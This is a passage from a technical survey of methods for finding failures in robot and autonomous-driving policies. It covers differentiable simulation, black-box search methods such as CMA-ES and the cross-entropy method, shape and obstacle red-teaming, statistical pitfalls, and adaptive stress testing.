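$$s_{t+1} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\, s_t + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{motion path}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial o}\left(\frac{\partial R}{\partial x}\, s_t + \frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta}\right)}_{\text{observation path}},$$

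and for a loss $L$ that depends on the states of a rollout of $T$ steps, the gradient is

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}\, s_t .$$

The motion path carries the physical effect of a change, and the observation path carries the policy's reaction to its observations. Suppose another car moves 1 m closer to the car under test. Along the motion path alone, the gap shrinks by 1 m. If the tested car detects this and swerves 0.8 m away, the gap shrinks by only 0.2 m. A gradient that omits the observation path then has the right sign but is five times too large. If the tested car swerves 1.2 m away, the gap grows by 0.2 m, so the gradient also has the wrong sign.

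Some parameters, such as a lamp's colour or the pattern on an object that the robot never touches, affect the rollout only through the camera. Without derivatives of the renderer, the computed gradient for these parameters is exactly zero.

### Why long rollouts are hard

Let $M_t$ be the total factor that multiplies $s_t$, over both paths. A change that enters the state at step $t$ reaches the end of the rollout multiplied by $M_{T-1}\cdots M_{t+1}$. In one dimension, $M_t$ is the factor $\rho$ from the example of the gripper that drifts sideways. Over 100 steps, a change grows about 13,800-fold if $\rho$ is 1.1 at every step, and shrinks to about 0.00003 of its size if $\rho$ is 0.9.

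In the growing case, the gradient is correct but holds only for tiny changes, since it predicts that a 1 mm change moves the final state by almost 14 m. In the shrinking case, the early steps have almost no influence on the final state, so a loss on the outcome gives the optimiser almost no gradient for adjusting them.

A gradient can also become unreliable without growing or shrinking much. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients computed in single and double precision through a simulated chain of masses and springs. After 20 steps the two gradients pointed in almost the same direction. Their cosine similarity fell to 0.79 after 80 steps and 0.48 after 320, although rounding had changed the loss by only about 0.02%. A tester can check for this by repeating the calculation in double precision. Cutting the rollout into shorter windows helps,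 but the gradient then misses effects that take longer than a window to appear.

### KING: steering the other cars

In *KING*, Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022) tested self-driving policies by changing how the cars around them move. They chose 80 routes in CARLA, an open driving simulator, and placed one, two or four other cars nearby. The search sets each of these cars' steering and acceleration at every step. A 20-second scenario has 80 steps, so four cars have 640 variables. A bicycle model, which reduces a car to one front and one rear wheel, turns the commands into motion. The model is easy to differentiate and rules out impossible moves such as sliding sideways.

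In each iteration, the program simulates the scenario with the tested policy reacting to the traffic, then changes the commands to lower the loss

$$L = \min_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_t d(x_t^0, x_t^i) + \lambda L_{\text{crash}} + \gamma L_{\text{road}} .$$

The first term is the average distance between the tested car, numbered 0, and whichever other car stays closest to it. The other two terms keep the surrounding cars from hitting each other and from leaving the road. A search succeeds only if the tested car collides while the surrounding cars stay on the road and don't hit each other.

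KING's gradient uses only the motion path. The policy still sees and reacts to the other cars in every simulated run, but the derivative ignores that reaction. Hanselmann and colleagues compared this shortcut with the full gradient and with several black-box methods, including the evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES. Each method had 180 seconds per scenario on one graphics card. The tested policy, AIM-BEV, receives a correct top-down map of the traffic, which the team could render differentiably. The collision rate is the share of scenarios in which the search succeeded:

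| Method | 1 car | 2 cars | 4 cars | Overall | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KING, motion path only | 86.3% | 82.5% | 78.8% | 82.5% | 1.90 |
| Both paths | 78.8% | 72.5% | 76.3% | 75.8% | 3.27 |
| CMA-ES | 67.5% | 75.0% | 62.5% | 68.3% | 1.40 |
| Random search | 62.5% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 66.7% | 1.38 |
| Bandit-TD, numerical gradients | 37.5% | 30.0% | 21.3% | 29.6% | 4.43 |

With 240 scenarios per method, the difference between two overall rates has a margin of error of about 7 to 8 points. KING's 14-point lead over CMA-ES is well above that margin, while CMA-ES is hardly better than random search. Gradients saved time only in the larger problems. With one car, KING, CMA-ES and random search all took 9 to 10 seconds per scenario to reach a collision rate of 50%. With four cars, KING took 6.4 seconds, CMA-ES 9.4 and random search 15.2.

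The result for both paths mainly reflects how long each iteration takes. In 180 seconds, the full gradient allows about 55 iterations and the shortcut about 95, and the 7-point gap is close to the margin of error. The comparison therefore does not show that the observation path is unhelpful. Hanselmann and colleagues expect that path to matter more as policies get better at avoiding collisions, which fits the example of the swerving car.

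The shortcut also works when the sensor simulation isn't differentiable. TransFuser, another driving policy, uses a camera and a LiDAR scanner, which CARLA's graphics engine simulates without derivatives. KING ran this engine forwards to produce the observations and sent the gradient only through the bicycle model. With four other cars, it found collisions in about 80% of scenarios. KING reported no black-box comparison for TransFuser, so the evidence for its advantage over black-box methods comes from AIM-BEV.

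Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable, because a rule-based driver given the exact state of the traffic could not avoid a collision in around 20% of the scenarios. The remaining failures included cut-ins, head-on collisions, bad merges and crashes at junctions.

The team retrained AIM-BEV on the rule-based driver's solutions to about 300 solvable scenarios, holding back a fifth of the scenarios for testing. The original policy collided in all the held-back scenarios. It collided in 28.6% of them after retraining on a mixture of ordinary and critical driving, and in 57.1% after further training on ordinary driving alone. The other cars replay fixed routes in this test, so driving slightly differently can be enough to avoid them. Hand-crafted junction scenarios are a better test because the search did not tailor them to this policy. In those scenarios, the mixture cut the collision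 rate from 17.5% to 8.1%, while the rate after training on ordinary data alone was 19.5%.

### RADIUM: sampling failures and repairing the policy

A search for the worst scene can return one extreme case, or many versions of the same one. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, instead draw scenes at random from a distribution that favours failures which are also plausible. Let $p_0(\theta)$ be the probability density of a scene in ordinary use, $C(\theta)$ the cost of the rollout, and $C^*$ the cost above which it counts as a failure. In the simplified form that they use for part of their theory, the distribution is

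$$p(\theta) \propto p_0(\theta)\, \exp\!\left(-\max(0,\; C^* - C(\theta))\right).$$

Suppose $C^* = 10$. A common scene with density 1 and cost 7 gets a weight of $e^{-3}$, or 0.05. A less common scene with density 0.2 and cost 11 keeps its full weight of 0.2. A very rare scene with density 0.01 and cost 50 gets 0.01. An optimiser that maximises cost alone would choose the very rare scene, but the sampler draws the less common scene 20 times as often as the very rare one. Near misses keep some weight, so the share of failures among the samples is not the policy's failure rate.

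To draw samples, the program starts from ordinary scenes and gradually increases the influence of the cost. It repeatedly proposes

$$\theta' = \theta + \epsilon\, \nabla \log p(\theta) + \sqrt{2\epsilon}\;\xi ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\xi$ is random noise. The gradient pulls the scene towards likely failures, and the noise lets it move on to other kinds. An acceptance test then usually rejects moves to much less probable scenes, which limits the damage from a bad gradient. With the gradient set to zero, the method becomes an ordinary random walk, so the team could compare versions with and without gradients.

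The same loop repairs the policy. The program samples new network weights, favouring those that stay close to the original and keep the cost below $C^*$ in the failures found so far. It then samples new failures against the repaired policies, because these policies may now handle the old ones. In one simulated overtaking task, the repaired policy no longer attempted the risky manoeuvre.

Dawson and colleagues wrote their own simulator and renderer so that gradients could follow both paths. In tasks without a camera, such as coordinating a group of drones, gradient-based methods produced policies with lower failure rates than black-box methods. In tasks with a camera, an ordinary gradient search did no better than a black-box one. The team suspects this is due to occlusion, because pixels change abruptly when one object moves in front of another, and the renderer's gradients become erratic.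 RADIUM did well in the camera tasks with and without gradients, and the gradients helped in only some of them.

These comparisons also use a different budget from KING's, giving each method the same number of simulated samples rather than the same computing time. In the driving and drone tasks with a camera, a rollout with gradients took 2.5 to 4.7 times as long as one without. Dawson and colleagues report that gradients at best halved the number of iterations, which would not make up for the slower rollouts.

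The hardware test used a one-tenth-scale car that overtakes other vehicles using a depth camera. The failure predicted in simulation also caused a crash on the physical car. In 20 trials with randomly drawn conditions, the original policy failed five times (25%) and the repaired policy once (5%). Chance could explain that difference, although it agrees with the drop from 4.4% to 0.6% in 1,000 simulated trials. The gap between simulation and hardware is clearer, because at a true failure rate of 4.4%, five or more failures would occur in only about one in 700 sets of 20 trials. The simulator therefore found a real failure but greatly understated how often the car would fail.

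### What contact does to a gradient

Cars in KING interact mostly by keeping their distance, and the run ends when they touch, but a robot arm has to touch things to do its job. Suppose a grasp succeeds if the object is less than 1 cm from its expected position and fails otherwise. The gradient of success with respect to the object's position is zero on both sides of this threshold and undefined at it, even though moving the object from 0.99 to 1.01 cm away makes the grasp fail.

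Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, analysed this problem for optimising robot controllers, and a search for failures faces the same jumps. They add random noise $w$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ and consider the average cost, which changes smoothly even if the cost itself jumps. Two estimates of its gradient from $N$ samples are

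$$\hat g_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla C(\theta + w_i), \qquad \hat g_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{C(\theta + w_i) - C(\theta)}{\sigma^2}\, w_i .$$

The estimate $\hat g_1$ needs a differentiable simulator, while $\hat g_0$ needs only the outcomes. In the grasp example, let the cost be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and let the position vary by $\sigma = 0.5$ cm. At the threshold, moving the object another millimetre raises the failure probability by about 8 percentage points. However, every sample in $\hat g_1$ is zero, so the estimate is zero and so is the sample variance. The estimate $\hat g_0$ is correct on average.

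Simulators often replace such a jump with a steep ramp, for example by treating contact as a stiff spring. If the ramp is 0.1 mm wide, about one sample in 125 lands on it, where the slope is 100 per centimetre. In batches of 50 samples, two in three have no sample on the ramp and give a gradient of exactly zero. A batch with one sample on the ramp gives 2 per centimetre, while the true value is 0.8. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias, since the estimate is right on average but a typical batch looks precise and is wrong.

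Stiffness alone can also make $\hat g_1$ unreliable by making its samples vary widely. When Suh and colleagues simulated one block pushing another, exact gradients worked better than gradient-free estimates with a soft contact spring, but worse once the spring was 100 times as stiff. Chaotic motion also made the samples vary widely in longer rollouts of a double pendulum. The variance of $\hat g_0$ does not depend on how steep the cost is, but it tends to grow with the number of values that the noise disturbs. Gradient-free estimates therefore suit problems with few parameters, hard contacts or long unstable rollouts, while exact gradients suit smooth motion with many parameters, as in KING.

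A tester can also combine the two estimates, usually by weighting each in inverse proportion to its variance. This fails if $\hat g_1$ is wrong but has a low variance, so Suh and colleagues shift the weight to $\hat g_0$ when the two disagree strongly. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* and confirmed the bias in small contact tasks. But on two simulated walking robots with stiffened contacts, weighting by variance at each time step worked best without any check for jumps. Variance may therefore be the larger problem in practice, although neither robot was tested on grasping.

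### Differentiable physics and reconstructed scenes since 2025

Several current simulators supply derivatives, including Brax, MuJoCo MJX, DiffTaichi and Newton (*Backpropagating Through Simulation*, 2026), but contact remains difficult. Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2025) show in *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* that MuJoCo MJX returns wrong gradients for hard impacts because its time steps are too coarse. Their version takes smaller steps when a collision requires them.

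Paulus and colleagues also address the lack of a gradient before two objects touch. If a billiard ball misses its target, a small change in the shot still misses, so the gradient is zero. Their program calculates the motion normally but adds weak forces between separated objects when it computes the gradient. They developed the method for learning and control, but a tester could use it to guide an arm towards knocking over a bottle. The result is no longer the true gradient, so the tester would have to confirm each failure with an ordinary rollout. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) also makes a drone's motion, observations and policy differentiable, but uses the gradients to adapt the policy rather than to find failures.

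Reconstructed scenes help with the observation path. Gaussian splatting represents a photographed scene as many coloured, semi-transparent blobs, and its renderer provides gradients for their positions, shapes and colours. *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025) applies projected gradient descent to the blobs. This gives a tester realistic images and a gradient, but the blobs have no mass or friction. An optimiser that can move them freely may also produce a scene that nobody could build. *DefenseSplat* (2026) describes attacks on such scenes as largely unexplored. *SimFoundry* (2026) uses video to build scenes that a physics simulator can run, and varies them by editing the objects, layout and task.

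These tools make it easier to search over appearance, but contact remains difficult. More exact gradients may not be enough either. In one test by Shu and colleagues, an approximate gradient had a median cosine of only 0.51 with the exact one, yet the optimisation ended about as well as it did with the exact gradient. In other tests, where the simulator could not match the target exactly, the exact gradient was far better.

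Many scene choices are also discrete and have no gradient, such as which object stands on the table or how many lanes a road has. *SPHINX* (2026) gives the mix of discrete and continuous choices in driving scenarios as a reason many recent methods train a model to generate scenarios instead of optimising each one directly. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes adversarial search in driving in terms of reinforcement learning, importance sampling and fuzzing, none of which needs a differentiable simulator.

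## Searching for failing environments without gradients

A tester who cannot differentiate a simulator can still run it, score the result and use the score to choose the next scene. This search treats the policy and the simulator as a black box, so it works even with hard contacts and discrete choices. It is also easier than proving that a policy never fails. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) points out that searching for a single failing run needs fewer assumptions about the policy and doesn't have to cover every starting state. But a search that finds no failures does little to show that the policy has none.

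### Parameters, score and budget

The tester first decides which parameters may vary and how far. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) varies eight for a pick-and-place task, including friction from 0.05 to 1.2, object mass from 50 g to 2 kg, and up to five obstacles. Kim samples mass on a logarithmic scale, so as many tests fall between 50 and 100 g as between 1 and 2 kg.

The search also needs a graded score, because a success alone doesn't show how close a scene came to failing. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe two common choices. For collisions, the score is usually the smallest distance between the robot and the obstacle during the run. For a formal requirement, it is the margin by which the run satisfied the requirement, called robustness. If an arm must stay at least 5 cm from a person, a run with a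 closest approach of 8 cm has a robustness of 3 cm, and a run with a closest approach of 4 cm has a robustness of −1 cm. When a requirement combines several quantities, the one with the largest values can dominate the score, so the tester has to put them on a common scale. Adaptive stress testing also rewards events that are likely to occur.

The last choice is how to divide the budget between scenes and repeats. With 3,200 rollouts, a tester can try 800 scenes four times each or 80 scenes forty times each. More scenes give the search more chances to find a failure, but fewer repeats make each result less reliable.

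### Random search and the cross-entropy method

The simplest search draws scenes at random. If a fraction $p$ of rollouts fail, the probability of seeing at least one failure in $n$ independent rollouts is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

Random search needs about 300 rollouts for a 95% chance of finding a failure if one rollout in 100 fails, and about 30,000 if one in 10,000 fails. It therefore suits common failures and fast simulators. It is easy to run in parallel, and any other method should beat it with the same number of rollouts.

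The cross-entropy method uses earlier results to decide where to look. It draws a batch of scenes from a normal distribution, keeps the ones that came closest to failing, called the elites, and fits the distribution to them. With $m$ elites in the set $E$, the new mean and variance are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in E}\theta_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in E}(\theta_i-\mu)^2 .$$

Suppose a robot pushes a block 3 cm wide in a straight line across a table, and the tester can move a thin upright rod $\theta$ cm to the right of its usual place. The centre of the block passes 9 cm to the right of that place. The clearance is therefore $|\theta-9|-1.5$ cm, and the block hits the rod if $\theta$ is between 7.5 and 10.5. The tester doesn't know this formula and only sees the clearance after each run. The search starts with mean 0 and standard deviation 4, tries ten positions per round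 and keeps four:

| Round | Positions tried (cm) | Elites (cm) | Their clearances (cm) | New mean | New standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7, −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 6.5, 4.5, 2.5, 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, collision | 6.5 | 1.1 |

A randomly drawn position has a 2.6% chance of causing a collision at the start, 5.7% after one round and 19% after two. No run failed in the first round, so a yes-or-no score would have been the same for all ten positions and would not have guided the search to the right.

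The method is easy to implement and works well with large batches. In the example, however, the standard deviation roughly halves each round. If it shrinks faster than the mean approaches the failures, the search stalls, so testers often keep the standard deviation above a minimum or change it only gradually. A single normal distribution also tends to settle on one group of failures and miss the others.

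### CMA-ES and Bayesian optimisation

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) also samples from a normal distribution and moves it towards the best scenes, while learning which parameters to change together. If a policy fails only when the lamp is low and the camera is tilted, CMA-ES can stretch its distribution along that combination instead of searching each parameter separately.

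It also measures the spread of the best scenes around the old mean instead of the new one. In the rod example, the four elites of the first round have a standard deviation of 2.2 cm around their own mean but 4.6 cm around the starting point. With the larger value, 14% of the next draws would cause a collision, compared with 5.7% with the smaller one. The full algorithm blends this spread with that of earlier rounds and adjusts the overall step size separately.

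Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, used CMA-ES to test vision-language-action models on LIBERO. They varied the rotation of objects, the position, width and strength of a light, or the place of an ordinary picture on the table. As in FLARE's search for a harmful spotlight, the score combined the deviation from the normal run, here in the actions, with a large bonus if the task failed. Each search ran for 50 rounds with ten samples per round. Failure rates, averaged over the four suites, were:

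| Change | OpenVLA, random | OpenVLA, optimised | π0.5, random | π0.5, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 23.5% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Object rotation | 56.0% | 83.0% | 35.0% | 86.0% |
| Light | 38.0% | 63.0% | 5.0% | 12.0% |
| Position of a picture | 33.0% | 71.0% | 12.0% | 46.0% |

The random columns give the failure rate at unselected settings, while the search could try hundreds of settings and keep the worst. A fairer comparison would also use the worst of 500 random settings. In KING's driving tests, CMA-ES was hardly better than random search with the same computing time.

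The failures can lie in a small part of the search range. Liu, Ruan and colleagues found a distribution of rotations under which π0.5 failed 98% of the time on the Spatial suite. When they made the distribution ten times wider, the failure rate fell to 18%, the same as for random rotations. A guided search is most useful when failures are concentrated like this. CMA-ES suits problems with up to a few dozen continuous parameters and a simulator fast enough to run hundreds or thousands of rollouts.

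Bayesian optimisation is designed for much smaller budgets, for example if each trial takes minutes or needs a person to reset the scene. It fits a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, to all results so far. For each untested scene, the model gives an expected score $\mu(\theta)$ and an uncertainty $s(\theta)$. One common rule picks the scene with the lowest value of

$$\mu(\theta)-\kappa\, s(\theta).$$

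Suppose the model predicts a clearance of 3 cm with an uncertainty of 0.5 cm for one scene, and 5 cm with an uncertainty of 3 cm for another. With $\kappa = 2$, the values are 2 cm and −1 cm, so the program tests the second scene, although its expected clearance is larger. The model can also account for noise in the results. Corso and colleagues recommend the method for resource-intensive or random evaluations, but warn that Gaussian processes scale poorly to many parameters and samples.

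All these methods become harder to use when the tester can change the scene at every time step, because the number of possible runs grows exponentially with their length. They work best on properties that stay fixed during a run, such as an object's shape.

### Geometric Red-Teaming: searching over shapes

A mesh represents an object's surface as thousands of small triangles. Moving every corner independently would give the search far too many parameters and mostly produce crumpled objects. The search in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead moves a few handle points while anchor points stay fixed, and the rest of the surface follows smoothly.

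A program first marks candidate points across the object's surface. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, then receives four views of the object with the points numbered, and the points' 3D coordinates, and proposes groups of handles. For a bowl, one group could widen or narrow the rim. Given a further prompt, the model ranks the groups by whether similar objects exist and how well the change would test a grasping policy. The proposals were less reliable for industrial parts such as USB connectors, so the team also chose handles manually.

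To deform the mesh, the program assigns each triangle a 3-by-3 matrix that describes how it should stretch and turn. Neighbouring triangles share corners, so they cannot all follow their matrices exactly. The program finds the corner positions $V$ that fit best:

$$V^* = \arg\min_V \left\lVert LV-\nabla^{T}AJ\right\rVert^2+\lambda\left\lVert K_aV-T_a\right\rVert^2 .$$

$J$ contains the matrices of all triangles. The first term makes the surface follow these matrices as closely as possible. $L$, $\nabla$ and $A$ encode how the triangles connect and how large they are. In the second term, $K_a$ selects the anchors and $T_a$ gives their fixed positions. The program then adjusts $J$ by gradient descent until the handles are close to their target positions. These gradients involve only the shape and do not pass through the simulator or the policy.

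The search tests ten shapes in each of ten rounds. It adds random noise to half of the handles of each shape, runs the policy and selects the shapes with the lowest success rates as elites. The next round starts from copies of these elites. Unlike the cross-entropy method, the published algorithm does not fit a new distribution to them. Changing only half of the handles preserves some of what already makes the policy fail while the search refines the rest.

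The main test used Contact-GraspNet, a network that proposes grasps from depth images, on 22 household objects. The simulator placed each shape in 64 slightly different poses, and one search took 6,400 grasps. In each grasp, the robot had to lift the object, move it 10 cm sideways and return without dropping it.

Goel and colleagues report the relative drop in success for the worst shape found. If a robot grasps the original object in 80% of trials and the worst shape in 20%, the drop is 75%. The averages over the 22 objects were:

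| Handles | Search | Drop in success |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | Gaussian noise only | 63.3% |
| Chosen by GPT-4o | Gaussian noise only | 65.1% |
| Heuristic | Elite selection | 68.4% |
| All candidates | Elite selection | 71.4% |
| Chosen by GPT-4o | Elite selection | 76.3% |

Most of the drop occurs even with heuristic handles and plain noise, so the grasping policy is sensitive to many shape changes. The two improvements work best together, since better handles add only 1.8 points to the drop with plain noise but 7.9 with elite selection.

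The best handles also depend on what the policy can sense. One plug-insertion policy received only positions and joint angles, so it could not perceive the new shape. For that policy, manually chosen handles near the contact surfaces caused a larger drop (74.0%) than GPT-4o's handles (67.4%). For a policy that also received a 3D point cloud, GPT-4o's handles caused a larger drop (77.7%) than the manually chosen ones (71.7%).

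Smoothness alone does not keep a shape close to the original, so the team also tested a limit $\tau$ on the average distance that the handles move. If the proposed movements $d_i$ of the $M$ handles exceed it, the program shrinks all of them by the same factor:

$$d_i \leftarrow d_i\,\min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\tau}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_j \lVert d_j\rVert}\right).$$

If three handles move by 2, 4 and 6 mm and the limit is 2 mm, the movements become 1, 2 and 3 mm. The limit made the failures less severe in every task:

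| Task | Handles | Drop without limit | Drop with limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping household objects | GPT-4o | 76.3% | 58.3% |
| Opening a drawer | Manual | 98.9% | 44.7% |
| Inserting a plug, positions only | Manual | 74.0% | 60.9% |
| Inserting a plug, with point cloud | Manual | 71.7% | 43.4% |

The bounded results are better evidence of sensitivity to small changes, but the limit applies to the average handle movement, so one of three handles can still move 6 mm if the other two stay in place. The team also tested printed versions of some shapes on physical robots and fine-tuned the insertion policies on shapes that the search found.

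### Placing obstacles from the robot's geometry

A tester who knows how a robot can move can use geometry to replace much of the trial and error. *Occluding the Solution Space* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) places boxes so that a motion planner cannot find a collision-free path for an arm. The method never queries the planner during the search.

The program samples 15,000 postures in which the arm touches neither the scene nor itself. It gives more weight to postures that leave the arm free to move in many directions and keep it away from obstacles. Then it divides the space into 2 cm cubes and adds each posture's weight to every cube the arm occupies, which produces a map of the space the arm is most likely to need.

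For a new task, the program places boxes with 5 cm sides one at a time, each where it covers the most weight not yet covered. Suppose one position covers a weight of 100, a second covers 90 but shares 70 with the first, and a third covers 60 elsewhere. The program picks the first and then the third, because the second would add only 20. Boxes must stay within a corridor between the start and the goal and at least 10 cm from both, so the program can't put a box on the target.

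The team tested three planners in three simulated scenes, with 500 runs per combination. In one scene, three boxes reduced one planner's success rate to 22.4%, compared with 77.2% when the boxes were placed randomly. With five boxes, no planner found a path in any scene, while success rates with five randomly placed boxes were between 73% and 99%. The map took about 21 minutes to compute, and each placement then took 1.3 seconds. An earlier method that queries the planner needed about 20 minutes for each task.

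The same boxes also caused vision-language-action models to fail. π0.5's success rate fell to 47.4% with one box, 14.2% with three and 0% with five. The planners usually reported that they had found no path, whereas the learned policies often slowed down, drifted into a box and got stuck.

A success rate of zero can mean that the planner missed a path or that no path existed. Tang and colleagues define a successful attack as one that leaves no path, but they measure whether a planner finds a path within five seconds. With three boxes, some runs still succeeded, so a path existed and the planner failed to find it in the other runs. With five boxes, there may have been no path, in which case reporting failure would be correct.

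### Failures that arise by chance

Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time in each of 500 scenes, and none of the scenes is harder than the others. If a tester runs each scene ten times, the probability of six successes or fewer is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{10}{k}\,0.9^k\,0.1^{10-k}\approx 0.0128 .$$

About six of the 500 scenes will therefore have a measured success rate of 60% or less by chance, and a search that reports only its worst scenes will report exactly these.

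Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average error when a program picks the best of $K$ noisy measurements. The same formula applies to picking the worst scene:

$$\text{overstatement} = (1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured results, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal values, about 2.5 for 100 scenes. If measured success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points and 60% of their variance reflects real differences, the worst of 100 scenes looks about 10 points worse than it is.

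This error also affects the drops Goel and colleagues report, because they take the worst of up to 100 shapes with 64 grasps each. If the trials are independent and shape has no effect, chance alone could produce a relative drop of about 16% for an object with 80% success. For an object with 25% success, the lowest level the team accepted, the drop could be about half. Selection alone therefore cannot explain the average drop of 76.3%, but it probably inflates it. The comparison between methods is less affected, since the team reports the worst shape for each method.

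This error appears in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They ran each scene four times and kept those with at least one failure and one success, so no selected scene could have a measured success rate above 75%. When they ran π0.5 again on a held-out subset of the scenes found by random sampling, it succeeded in 77.4% of trials. Many of these scenes were evidently easier than they first seemed. Scenes found by CMA-ES were harder, with 55.0% success on the new runs.

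The remedy is to rerun each reported failure with fresh random seeds, since the old seeds could repeat the same unlucky runs, and to use only the new runs for the estimate. If the tester reruns the six unlucky scenes 20 times each, a harmless scene has about a 1 in 2,400 chance of again showing 60% or less.

A fixed seed does not guarantee the same result either. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), varying computation times and communication delays on a Leo Rover could change the outcome of identical tests. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which about a third of CARLA driving scenarios were potentially unstable in this way. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running tests in two simulators and trusting the results more when the simulators agree,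 but this can discard a real failure that only one simulator models correctly.

### Hard scenes and impossible scenes

A repeatable failure may reveal nothing about the policy if the instruction no longer describes the scene. This happens, for example, when the instruction is to pick up the bowl next to the plate and the search moves the bowl to the other end of the table. Zhao and colleagues repair such scenes by moving the objects as little as possible until the instruction matches the scene again. They also subtract the size of the repair from the score, which steers the search away from invalid scenes.

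The team scores a scene zero if all four rollouts fail, because no run has shown that the scene is possible. This removes impossible scenes, but also some of the most serious failures. A scene that the policy solves 10% of the time has a 66% chance of scoring zero. A solvability check with another controller or policy, as in the tests by Cui and colleagues, would let the tester keep such a scene.

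The parameter ranges affect the result as much as the search method does. When Zhao and colleagues sampled all 25 parameters uniformly over their full ranges, 3,200 rollouts produced no scenes with mixed results for π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5. Sampling close to the normal scene produced hundreds of them. In most of the extreme scenes the policies always failed, so the results couldn't show which change had caused the failure or whether any robot could have done the task.

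Wide ranges also make the object-rotation results of Liu, Ruan and colleagues hard to interpret. The researchers allowed any orientation, to include cases such as a knocked-over cup. A useful household robot should cope with that cup, but objects in some other orientations may be impossible for this gripper to grasp. The 86% failure rate of π0.5 may include both kinds of scene, and only checking whether each scene is solvable could separate them.

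## Estimating how likely a failure is

If a failure recurs on fresh runs, in a scene that another controller can solve, the policy has a real weakness. It may still be too rare to matter, and the search that found it can't settle this, because it steered towards the failure on purpose. Corso and colleagues separate three tasks that need different methods. The example of the block and the rod illustrates them, if the rod's position in ordinary use follows a normal distribution around its usual place with a standard deviation of 4 cm:

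- Falsification looks for any failure. A rod 9 cm to the right is one.
- Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability density. This is a rod 7.5 cm to the right, the nearest position at which the block hits it.
- Failure probability estimation adds up the probability of all failures. The rod lies between 7.5 and 10.5 cm to the right in 2.6% of runs.

Falsification needs no distribution, but the other two tasks are undefined without one.

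### Adaptive stress testing

The rod stays in place during a run, whereas gusts, sensor noise and other people's movements change at every step. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, search for the most likely sequence of such disturbances that ends in a failure. They treat the search as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The search program makes the decisions, and its action at each step is a disturbance $x_t$. The system under test is part of the simulator and reacts to it. The reward is

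$$R_t = \begin{cases} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{during the run} \\ R_E & \text{at the end, after a failure} \\ -d & \text{at the end, without a failure.} \end{cases}$$

Here $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability density of the disturbance in state $s_t$, and $d$ is the miss distance, which measures how close a safe run came to failing. The bonus $R_E$ must be large enough that a failing run scores higher than a safe one. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the highest-scoring failing run is also the most likely one.

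Suppose a robot arm spills a cup after either of two sequences. The first is ten moderate pushes, each with a probability of 0.1. The second is one hard push with a probability of 0.0001 and nine ordinary steps, each with a probability of 0.5. The log-likelihoods are −23.0 and −15.4, so the program selects the second sequence, which is about 2,000 times as likely.

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They had only a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so they could not save a situation and return to it. Instead, they searched over seeds for the simulator's random number generator. Each seed fixes the disturbance in one step, so replaying a sequence of seeds restores an earlier situation.

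Monte Carlo tree search then builds a tree of seed sequences. At each point $s$ in the tree, it picks the seed $x$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,x)}} .$$

$Q$ is the average total reward after choosing that seed, $N(s)$ counts the visits to the point, and $N(s,x)$ counts how often the search has tried the seed there. The second term favours seeds the search has rarely tried. The supply of seeds is practically unlimited, so the program adds a new one at a point only while the number already there is below $0.5\,N(s)^{0.85}$, which is about 25 after 100 visits. Once a run leaves the tree, the program picks the remaining disturbances at random.

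The team defined a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. With 2,000 simulated runs per encounter, the search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. Plain random simulation found none with the same computing time. In one case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted, so the aircraft following the software's instruction to climb started from below the other one.

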